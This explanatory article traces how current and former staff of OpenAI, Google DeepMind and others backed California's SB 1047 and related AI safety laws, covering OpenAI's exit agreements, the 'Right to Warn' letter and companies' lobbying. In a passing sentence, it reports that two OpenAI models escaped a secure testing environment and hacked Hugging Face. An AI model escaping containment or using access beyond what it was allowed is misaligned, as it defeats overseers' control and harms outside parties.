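# AI company employees who publicly backed safety laws their employers opposed

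## The companies, the bills and what it means to break with an employer

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Meta, which owns Facebook and lets anyone download its Llama models. Since 2024, current and former employees of these companies have publicly backed AI safety laws that their employers opposed or would not fully endorse. They have shown their support mostly through open letters and, in 2026, also through campaign donations.

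The laws are mainly state laws. As of 2024, Congress had not regulated AI, and the companies' safety commitments to governments were voluntary. California's SB 1047 came first. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. It would have required safety protocols for very costly AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener's SB 53, a narrower law about disclosing safety practices, took its place in 2025. New York has the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the state Assembly. Preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject, is an issue for all of them.

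### Disclosure, advocacy and protest

A whistleblower discloses facts about wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation. Many of the people in these cases disclosed nothing, though press reports tend to call any AI employee who speaks out a whistleblower.

Within a few months, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in 2024, both made a disclosure about the company and advocated for a bill. As The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* recounts, he alleged a breach of OpenAI's internal safety procedures in 2022, when Microsoft released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. This was disclosure because it was a factual claim that an investigator could confirm or refute. He also said that he supported SB 1047, partly because of its whistleblower clauses. A professor with no access to OpenAI could have advocated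 for the bill with the same argument, though perhaps with less effect.

Protesting an employer's own decision is also different from backing a law the employer opposes. Google employees spoke out in 2021 after the company fired the co-leads of its Ethical AI team, a decision Google could have reversed on its own.

The difference has legal consequences. The Markup reported that existing California law mainly protects employees who report violations of state law. SB 1047 would also have protected employees who reported dangers that broke no law, but only if they reported them to the attorney general or the labor commissioner. It would not have covered an engineer's signature on a letter urging the governor to approve a bill, or Kokotajlo's interviews with journalists, because neither is a report to one of those officials.

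Disclosure and advocacy can overlap. "A Right to Warn", a June 2024 open letter by current and former staff of OpenAI and Google, argued for a freedom to disclose and addressed its requests to the companies. Employees' public support for SB 1047 later that summer was clearly advocacy.

### How a California bill reaches the governor

A California bill must pass both the Senate and the Assembly. In each house it goes through one or more policy committees, then an appropriations committee that weighs its cost, then a vote of all the members. If the second house amends the bill, the first must vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it, according to the California Budget & Policy Center. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

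SB 1047 passed its early votes easily. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* records votes of 32 to 1 in the Senate on 21 May 2024, 8 to 0 in the Assembly's privacy committee on 18 June and 9 to 1 in its judiciary committee on 2 July. The appropriations committee heavily amended the bill and passed it in mid-August. The full Assembly passed it on 28 August, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day, by 30 to 9 according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he had until the end of the month to decide.

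Committees change the wording of bills, and much of that work happens before anyone speaks in public. Committee staff write an analysis of each bill before its hearing, which is why the California Globe advises people to send in their views beforehand. When the judiciary committee took up its bills on 2 July, its chair limited each side to two main witnesses with about two minutes each, as the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) shows. At the privacy committee's hearing on SB 1047, Wiener opened by thanking the staff and agreed to the amendments already in their analysis, according to CalMatters.

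One of those amendments shows how an outsider can influence a bill at this stage. Earlier drafts offered a "limited duty exemption" to developers who could show, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that does not yet exist. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the June hearing, quotes the objection at length, calls the rule confusing and proposes abolishing the exemption. The amendment left every developer of a covered model with the full set of duties, a result the Chamber may not have wanted.

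After a bill leaves its last committee, there is little left to ask for except its approval or rejection. The opponents' letters follow the legislative calendar closely. Meta wrote to Wiener in June. On 23 August the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told Assembly members to vote against the bill, and on 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto.

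Insiders spoke publicly at three points while the bill was pending. "A Right to Warn" appeared about two weeks before the June hearing, and the committee's staff opened their analysis with a long quotation from it. Two former OpenAI employees wrote in August, when legislators had settled most of the text but still had votes to cast. More than 100 employees of frontier developers wrote to Newsom in September, when the decision was his alone and he could not amend the bill.

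### What SB 1047 would have required

Accounts of SB 1047 often describe an abandoned draft. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training both used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. A company that further trained someone else's covered model became the developer of a new one only if that extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the thresholds for operations, but the dollar figures would change only with inflation. The bill was aimed at the next generation of models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in June 2024 that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the required computing.

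Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test for dangerous capabilities and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and show the attorney general the full one on request. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy it controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves.

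Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", keep records of its tests and put safeguards in place. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

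Liability depended on whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. A court would consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it and how it compared with those of similar companies. If a violation caused death, injury, damage to property or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. A court could award damages as well. The attorney general could also seek a court order against a developer before any harm had occurred.

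Under the whistleblower section, developers could not stop employees from giving information to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, or punish them for doing so. These protections applied if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the bill's safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if no law had been broken. The section also covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers. Developers had to run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and give monthly updates to anyone who raised one.

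The bill described in the June analysis was tougher in some respects. It required a developer's protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model. August's amendments replaced this with reasonable care, which the bill campaign's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The standard therefore applied to the developer's conduct rather than to the outcome. The amendments also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have received the companies' filings and accredited their auditors. A nine-member board and an existing agency took over part of its work. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists the removal of criminal penalties for perjury among the changes. The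 final text also omits the June version's rules on uniform pricing for computing and AI models, and its express power for courts to order the deletion of a model.

The whistleblower section, by contrast, grew. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shows that the bill already had a whistleblower clause in March 2024, months before "A Right to Warn". In March and June, the clause covered only reports to the attorney general that a developer was out of compliance. It was later extended to reports to the labor commissioner and reports of conduct that was lawful but dangerous.

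### What Google, Meta and Anthropic wrote

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill and said it preferred federal regulation. The other three companies had each also written to lawmakers.

In a letter quoted by The Markup, Google predicted that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener five pages of objections in June. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he argued that the bill demanded safety tests that had no accepted benchmarks and put unrealistic obligations on companies that release their models openly. Meta said that developers would stop sharing their code if they were held responsible for whatever others did with it, and that this would hurt the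 small firms that build on free models. Wiener replied that the bill did not cover startups or ban open release.

Both were partly right. A startup had no duties as a developer under the bill unless it spent more than $100 million training its own model or more than $10 million further training someone else's covered model. The shutdown rule did not apply to downloaded copies. But the final text still required developers to take reasonable care over modified versions of their models, including those modified by outsiders. It also still did not define the tests, so Meta's complaint about benchmarks remained valid after all the amendments. But the Chamber's veto request accused the bill of "demanding unrealistic guarantees", which describes the June draft better than the text sent to Newsom, although the final text kept the customer checks for cloud providers that the Chamber also attacked.

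The Markup found little about whistleblowers in the lengthy letters from Meta, Microsoft and Google, and Google declined to comment on the subject. Anthropic, by contrast, asked for less whistleblower protection.

In its first letter, on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill in its current form, and would commit to supporting it only if the legislature made all of the changes it proposed. It accepted the bill's premise that catastrophic risks were likely in the near future and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage them. It objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred, arguing that safety practice was too new for the state to prescribe. As evidence, it said that its leaders had spent months drafting an internal safety policy, and the first product launch under it still uncovered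 many ambiguities. It wanted the state to require companies to publish a safety protocol, penalize them for lying about it, and otherwise hold them liable only if a catastrophe happened and a poor protocol had contributed.

Anthropic's position on liability was closer to Wiener's than to the Chamber's. The Chamber held that responsibility should rest with the user who intended the harm. Anthropic replied that courts rightly do not blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses it to plan an attack, because the manufacturer cannot prevent that, whereas a developer can in principle train an AI system to refuse. It is hard to accept this argument and still reject all liability for developers. But someone who doubts that such training works reliably has a reason to side with the Chamber, or to want stricter rules than Anthropic did.

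The August amendments gave Anthropic much of what it had asked for, removing the Frontier Model Division, the pricing rules and the references to perjury. Anthropic did not get 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, or the removal of customer checks for cloud providers. The legislature also refused its request to exclude contractors from whistleblower protection and limit that protection to reports of false statements about a protocol and failures to follow it. Anthropic had argued that broad wording might encourage leaks of intellectual property under a thin pretext of safety.

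On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote again, this time to Newsom, in a letter signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version, and that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. He thought companies like Anthropic could feasibly bear the burden. His remaining concerns included unclear powers over auditors, and whistleblower protections that he called overly expansive and open to abuse. The letter was favourable overall but did not ask the governor to sign the bill, so whether it counts as support is partly a matter of judgement.

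Breaking with an employer meant different things at different companies. An OpenAI employee who backed SB 1047 contradicted the company outright, and someone at Google or Meta came close to doing so. An Anthropic employee who backed it went only a little further than the company had. A year later Anthropic did endorse a California bill, SB 53, which legislative staff described as much narrower than SB 1047.

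### The cases in order

| Date | Who spoke | For what | Where the employer stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google, in "A Right to Warn" | Company commitments to openness and to safe ways of raising concerns; no bill | OpenAI pointed to its existing whistleblower policy |
| August 2024 | Two former OpenAI employees | SB 1047 | OpenAI opposed it |
| September 2024 | More than 100 current and former staff of frontier developers | The governor's signature on SB 1047 | OpenAI opposed it; Google and Meta had criticised it; Anthropic leaned in favour without endorsing it |
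| 2025 | Current and former staff of frontier developers | SB 53, and the states' freedom to pass such laws | Anthropic endorsed SB 53 |
| 2026 | OpenAI staff, as campaign donors | Candidates who had sponsored AI safety laws | OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 |
| July 2026 | Staff of frontier developers | The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" | Two employers endorsed the letter |

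## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter, May and June 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, in which they promised never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the company shares or share-like units they had already earned. Vox reported on the practice on 17 May, and within a week OpenAI had dropped most of it. Some of the people who had faced that choice then signed the letter "A Right to Warn".

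### How the exit agreements worked

The promise was part of a general release, a document in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main clauses. Employees agreed never to disparage OpenAI to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause listed disparaging statements separately from defamatory ones, so it could cover true criticism. Employees also agreed to keep the terms confidential forever. If they broke either promise, they were liable for all damages OpenAI might incur.

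Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had signed away the right to voice them. This mattered because some former OpenAI staff had moved to government AI safety institutes and to organisations that test AI models. The LessWrong post estimates that more than 500 people may have signed. The estimate is rough because it rests on an incomplete staff list, and several people originally named in the post replied that they had never signed.

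OpenAI is a private company, so its employees cannot sell their equity on a stock exchange and have to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company arranges. Under OpenAI's separation letter, departing employees had to sign within 60 days to keep their vested units. When one employee declined and took legal advice, the company instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his equity but had no way to sell it. In at least two cases the documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer.

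It is hard to know how much criticism the agreements prevented. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed one of the agreements, commented under the LessWrong post that enforcing one would have looked extremely bad for the company. He thought the effect depended on how constrained each person felt, and that some people might not have noticed the clause.

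Beth Barnes, the head of research at the testing organisation METR, had signed too. She wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. In her experience, ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to keep people quiet, because they cover anything an employee has seen inside the company. She also mentioned that companies could informally make life harder for critics and their colleagues. If she was right, removing the non-disparagement clause would solve only part of the problem.

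### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later backed SB 1047, left OpenAI without signing its exit agreement. In a September 2024 profile, TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million. When the LessWrong user simeon_c suggested that donors should compensate him, Kokotajlo replied that the equity was probably at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, the family had no more than about $350,000 apart from the equity.

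Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, although he was not yet sure what he would say and was a little scared of media attention. Another user asked whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. A third replied that a secret promise not to criticise a leading AI company should disqualify a person from leadership in AI safety or policy, work Kokotajlo might well go on to do. Kokotajlo said he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

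He kept the equity in the end, but when he refused, he could not have known that OpenAI would back down. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe his decision as a gamble, which is more accurate than saying that he gave up $2 million. They credit media coverage for the company's retreat and say that the law offered him little protection.

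Although he had refused to sign the exit agreement, he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined OpenAI. He could call the company reckless and talk about the exit agreement, which people who had signed it could not safely do, but revealing internal documents or test results was still a legal risk.

### What OpenAI changed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X on 18 May. He wrote that the threat to equity should never have been in the company's documents and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published a separation letter, signed by Kwon, that contained the threat. It also published corporate documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company wide powers over former employees'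 equity. The documents made both men's explanations harder to accept, although executives sign many papers they have not read closely.

Altman, Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork. It released former employees from their promises not to disparage the company, unless OpenAI had made the same promise to them.

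The argument over what Altman knew continued in April 2025, when a group of former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In an accompanying declaration, the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov said that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge and involvement, Fortune (2025) reported. By then Markov was working for Anthropic, a competitor.

OpenAI seems to have released most former employees from their promise not to criticise the company. Only five had said so publicly when the LessWrong post appeared, and its writers suspected that many remained bound. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter, replied that about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the change, and many others since, had told her they were released. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 gave a reason for the silence. The company's email released him from the promise,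 but as he read it, he still wasn't allowed to mention that the promise had existed. He asked human resources for permission before he said anything.

OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. The changes left confidentiality agreements in place.

### Who signed the letter

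*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared twelve days after OpenAI's message to its former staff. The letter is dated Tuesday, 4 June 2024. Press reports of it are dated both 4 and 5 June, but the New York Post (2024), writing on the 5th, also places the letter on Tuesday.

Thirteen people signed, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Five were current employees and six were anonymous.

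| Company | Current, named | Current, anonymous | Former, named | Former, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of an AI company to sign the letter under his own name. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two former ones. This fits the signatories' statement that some of them feared retaliation, although they may have had other reasons. Kokotajlo and Hilton were among the five former OpenAI employees who gave their names. Nobody from Meta signed. The New York Post lists Anthropic as one of the employers, but the only link was that Nanda had once worked there.

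The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, represented the group without charge. According to TIME, he told the New York Times that employees were an important line of defence on safety, and that this defence would fail if they could not speak without retribution.

### What the signatories asked for

They asked companies that develop advanced AI to commit to four principles:

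1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. It would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the same bodies or with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
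4. It would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first request in May. But the request's ban on "hindering" covers more than cancelling equity. It would also stop a company from excluding critics from tender offers, which OpenAI had not firmly ruled out.

The letter asked that employees be able to raise concerns anonymously even with their own company's board. The case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, suggests why. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* recounts Aschenbrenner's claim that he sent the board a memo about weak security, and that the company later told him it would not have fired him without the memo. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information, which he says contained nothing confidential.

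The letter made no specific allegation against any company. Kokotajlo, who helped organise it, did tell the New York Times that Microsoft had released an OpenAI model without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers not to expect jaw-dropping revelations and offered the signatories' confidentiality agreements as a possible explanation. That explanation is plausible and consistent with what Barnes had written, but it would sound just as plausible whether or not the signatories knew of something alarming, so readers could not take the lack of detail as evidence either way.

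### How the companies responded

OpenAI told the New York Times that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest" AI systems. It agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said it would keep engaging with governments and civil society, but it did not accept or reject any of the four requests. Two months later, when reporters asked about Kokotajlo and the treatment of whistleblowers, a spokesperson said that company policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, according to The Markup. This addressed part of what the signatories wanted, but the spokesperson did not mention anonymity, independent organisations or the public. Google DeepMind did not comment publicly or reply to TIME.

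### Would the requests have exposed trade secrets?

AI companies have reason to resist such requests because employees who air their concerns in public may give away valuable secrets. Anthropic raised a similar worry in July 2024 about the whistleblower clause in SB 1047.

Most of the letter withstands this objection. A former employee can call a company reckless without revealing how it trains its models, so a ban on non-disparagement agreements would put no secrets at risk. The anonymous process would send information to directors, regulators and an independent organisation, and a company could require that organisation to keep it confidential. The request for open criticism applies only "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected".

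The request about confidential information has no such exception. The signatories accepted that employees should not release confidential material "unnecessarily", and that they should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. But some risks are hard to explain without technical detail. An engineer reporting a faulty safeguard might have to describe how the company built it. The letter also does not define an adequate process or name anyone to decide when one has failed, so an employee who merely disliked the outcome could claim that it had.

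Until a company created such a process, its employees would have been free to go straight to the public. That gave companies worried about leaks a reason to create one quickly. The objection is a fair criticism of loose drafting, but not a good reason to reject the other three requests.

### From company promises to legislation

Although the signatories addressed companies, the reasons they gave were mostly about gaps in the law.

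The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the capabilities and risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. Without effective government oversight, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking to anyone except the company that may be at fault. They considered ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

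Suppose a researcher finds that a new model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. If no law sets a safety standard for the release, the company may have done nothing illegal. A law that protects people who report violations would then do little to protect the researcher, however serious the danger.

A legislature can close this gap either by protecting employees who report serious dangers as well as crimes, or by regulating the dangerous conduct so that employees who report it are reporting a violation. A company can do neither. It can promise not to retaliate, but its managers can later change the policy, and a promise by OpenAI does not protect employees at Meta. The signatories had written that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to overcome the companies' financial incentives, which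 is a better argument for a law than for the voluntary commitments they were requesting.

California legislators soon used it that way when they expanded the whistleblower section of SB 1047. The bill offered less than the signatories had asked for. It did not protect anyone who took confidential information to the press, which made trade secrets safer but left out the right to warn the public.

The Markup reported that Kokotajlo called the bill a step in the right direction but not enough, and that he still wanted companies to let employees take their concerns to independent experts who could check them. He said some of the people who worried would turn out to be wrong and others right.

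## Two former OpenAI employees answer the company on SB 1047, August 2024

On 21 August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo answered the next day with a letter to Governor Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. Saunders, a research engineer, had left OpenAI in February, and Kokotajlo had left in April. Both had signed "A Right to Warn" in June to ask companies for promises, and their new letter asked the state to make the bill law.

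The Assembly's appropriations committee had softened the bill by then, and the changes had largely persuaded Anthropic but not OpenAI.

### OpenAI's case for federal rules

OpenAI mainly objected to a state making the rules. SB 1047 dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Kwon considered a matter of national security. He thought the expertise lay with federal bodies such as the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the new US AI Safety Institute. Few people have that expertise, and he argued that states would dilute it by competing for them. He also said that one federal framework would help the US stay ahead of China, and that federal authorities could best handle policy on openly released models because it involves export controls and investment rules.

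The point about expertise is reasonable, since a state attorney general's office probably has few specialists in biological weapons. But SB 1047 left testing to developers and much of the checking to outside auditors, and it would not have stopped any federal agency from doing the same work.

Kwon's other argument was that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, for the stronger claim that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from the state. He did not say that OpenAI itself would leave.

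As alternatives, he listed three federal bills that OpenAI supported. One would give the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, another would widen access to resources for AI research, and the third would pay for AI education. He left matters such as biased hiring software, deepfakes and data centre construction to the states.

Wiener responded that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly true, because although Kwon named the safety protocols, the attorney general's role and the proposed Board of Frontier Models, he objected only to a state having charge of them. Wiener would have had to drop the bill to meet that objection, whereas he could meet Anthropic's complaints by rewriting clauses.

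### Would Congress act in time?

Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, replied that the state could not wait for Congress, whose leaders had said they were unwilling to pass meaningful AI regulation. If Congress ever did act, it could preempt California's law. This is a good answer to Kwon, because the state law would fill the gap unless Congress chose to replace it, but it is a weaker answer to a company that has to comply with the state law in the meantime.

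They also wrote that the federal bills OpenAI had cited did not protect whistleblowers and would not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. None of the three bills, as Kwon himself described them, would restrict what a developer could release.

Later events support the two former employees on timing. A year later OpenAI (2025) was still asking for national standards, and warned Newsom about some 1,000 bills in state legislatures. By the summer of 2026 California, New York and Illinois had frontier safety laws, whose sponsors appear together in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Kwon was therefore right to expect several states to write their own rules, though they did so partly because Congress had not written any.

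OpenAI has since weakened its own argument that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. On 21 August 2026, exactly two years after Kwon's letter, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it was the first major AI company to ask for changes to SB 53.

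Kwon may still have been sincere in 2024. The request came a month after two OpenAI models had escaped from a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an incident like that can change a company's position. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could act as a "moat" around OpenAI because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for compliance, though he thought the rules might be necessary.

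### Voluntary promises and legal duties

Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that OpenAI and other developers had already agreed to most of what SB 1047 would require, in voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. They said the main difference was that the bill would make companies show the public that they were keeping those commitments and hold them accountable if they did not.

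This was roughly right about safety testing and written protocols, but it understated what the bill added, above all the outside audits and financial penalties. A company can sincerely intend to keep a promise and still not want a court to decide whether it took reasonable care, but OpenAI did not make that argument. Kwon cited the voluntary commitments as evidence of federal progress, which raised the question of why making them law would do so much damage.

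A few days later, in an interview with Goldman (2024) for *Exodus at OpenAI*, Kokotajlo called the company's opposition "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". He said the plan was for OpenAI and others in the industry to study the long-term risks, agree voluntarily on how to respond when models crossed dangerous thresholds, and then offer the results as a template for legislation. If that is accurate, the voluntary commitments were meant to become law eventually. But he produced no document, and a plan to support legislation in general would not necessarily have included a California law.

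In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could expose the company to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The same complaint in 2024 could not have led to a penalty under state AI law.

### The warning that developers would leave

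Saunders and Kokotajlo called fears of a mass exodus "contrived" and gave two reasons. The first was that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. Wiener said the same and called the warning a "tired argument", according to Fortune (2024). The point is strong, because a developer that moved to Texas would still have been covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

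Their second reason was that OpenAI had said the same thing about the EU's AI Act, "but it didn't happen". They linked to a May 2023 Reuters report on Sam Altman's threat to leave the EU. The comparison was weaker than they made it sound, because Altman was talking about his own company, whereas Kwon was predicting what other people would do. The AI Act had also come into force only in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025, so it was too early to say that nobody had left because of it.

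Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, nobody could test the prediction on that bill. The nearest substitute is SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. OpenAI, at least, has stayed in California. OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom from its San Francisco address on 28 August 2026 to support a bill on children's use of chatbots. The week before, the company had asked for a tougher SB 53. That request is better evidence than the address, because a company that found California's rules unbearable would be unlikely to ask for more of them.

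That is evidence against the general warning that state regulation of frontier models drives developers away. It is weaker evidence against Kwon's specific prediction, because SB 53 is a much lighter law than the one he opposed. Kwon had also written about individual engineers and entrepreneurs, and one company's address does not show whether they have moved.

### Altman's calls for regulation

The two men also accused Altman, their former boss, of inconsistency. They wrote that he had called for government intervention when he testified before the Senate in May 2023, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democratic members of Congress, had quoted the testimony in more detail in a letter to Altman earlier that August. He had said it was vital for AI companies to meet safety requirements, including internal and external testing before release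 and publication of the results, much of which SB 1047 would have required.

But Altman was speaking to Congress, and a person can consistently want federal regulation and oppose a state's version of it. Saunders and Kokotajlo also quoted Altman saying OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation", which is harder to reconcile with opposing the bill. They took that quotation from the complaint in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, so an opponent in court had selected it, and people tend to make such broad statements before they have seen a bill.

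### How OpenAI responded

An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047" and referred the reporter to Kwon's letter (*Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2024). The spokesperson did not say what the two had mischaracterized.

The complaint has some basis. A reader who saw only the passage about Altman would not learn that OpenAI favoured federal regulation, and "mass exodus of AI developers" is stronger than anything Kwon wrote in his own words. But the pair discussed the federal alternative elsewhere in their letter and explained why they thought it inadequate.

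Their claims about OpenAI's motives were weaker. They said that the company's complaints "don't seem in good faith", and that it knew the federal proposals were no substitute for SB 1047. Both men had left months before Kwon wrote, and they offered no evidence of how OpenAI had reached its position.

### What they knew from the inside

Any well-informed outsider could have made the arguments about Congress, the voluntary commitments, the exodus and Altman's testimony, but not Saunders and Kokotajlo's claim that GPT-4 "was deployed prematurely in India in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures".

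Kokotajlo had first described this to the New York Times in June. He said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from the deployment safety board, a joint Microsoft-OpenAI body that was supposed to review new models for major risks. He said the board did nothing to stop a wider release when it found out. Roose (2024) reported that Microsoft withdrew its denial after the article appeared. Microsoft confirmed that a small test had included results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

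The test was partly visible to outsiders. In November 2022 a user in India had complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed", as Fortune (2023) reported the following February. But outsiders could not tell that nobody had obtained the board's approval. OpenAI's directors may not have known either. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, Altman did not tell them about the unapproved test.

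So the central claim held up, although Kokotajlo had heard it second-hand. The August letter was worded less carefully. It left out that Microsoft had run the test, and it described the procedures as internal to OpenAI, whereas Microsoft describes them as a joint process that the two companies set up in 2021.

SB 1047 would probably not have applied to the incident, because the models of the time fell well short of its computing threshold. The incident matters because a voluntary procedure failed, with no public consequence until a former employee spoke about it. If the bill had covered the model, the attorney general could have asked to see the full protocol, and an employee who reported a breach of it would have had legal protection.

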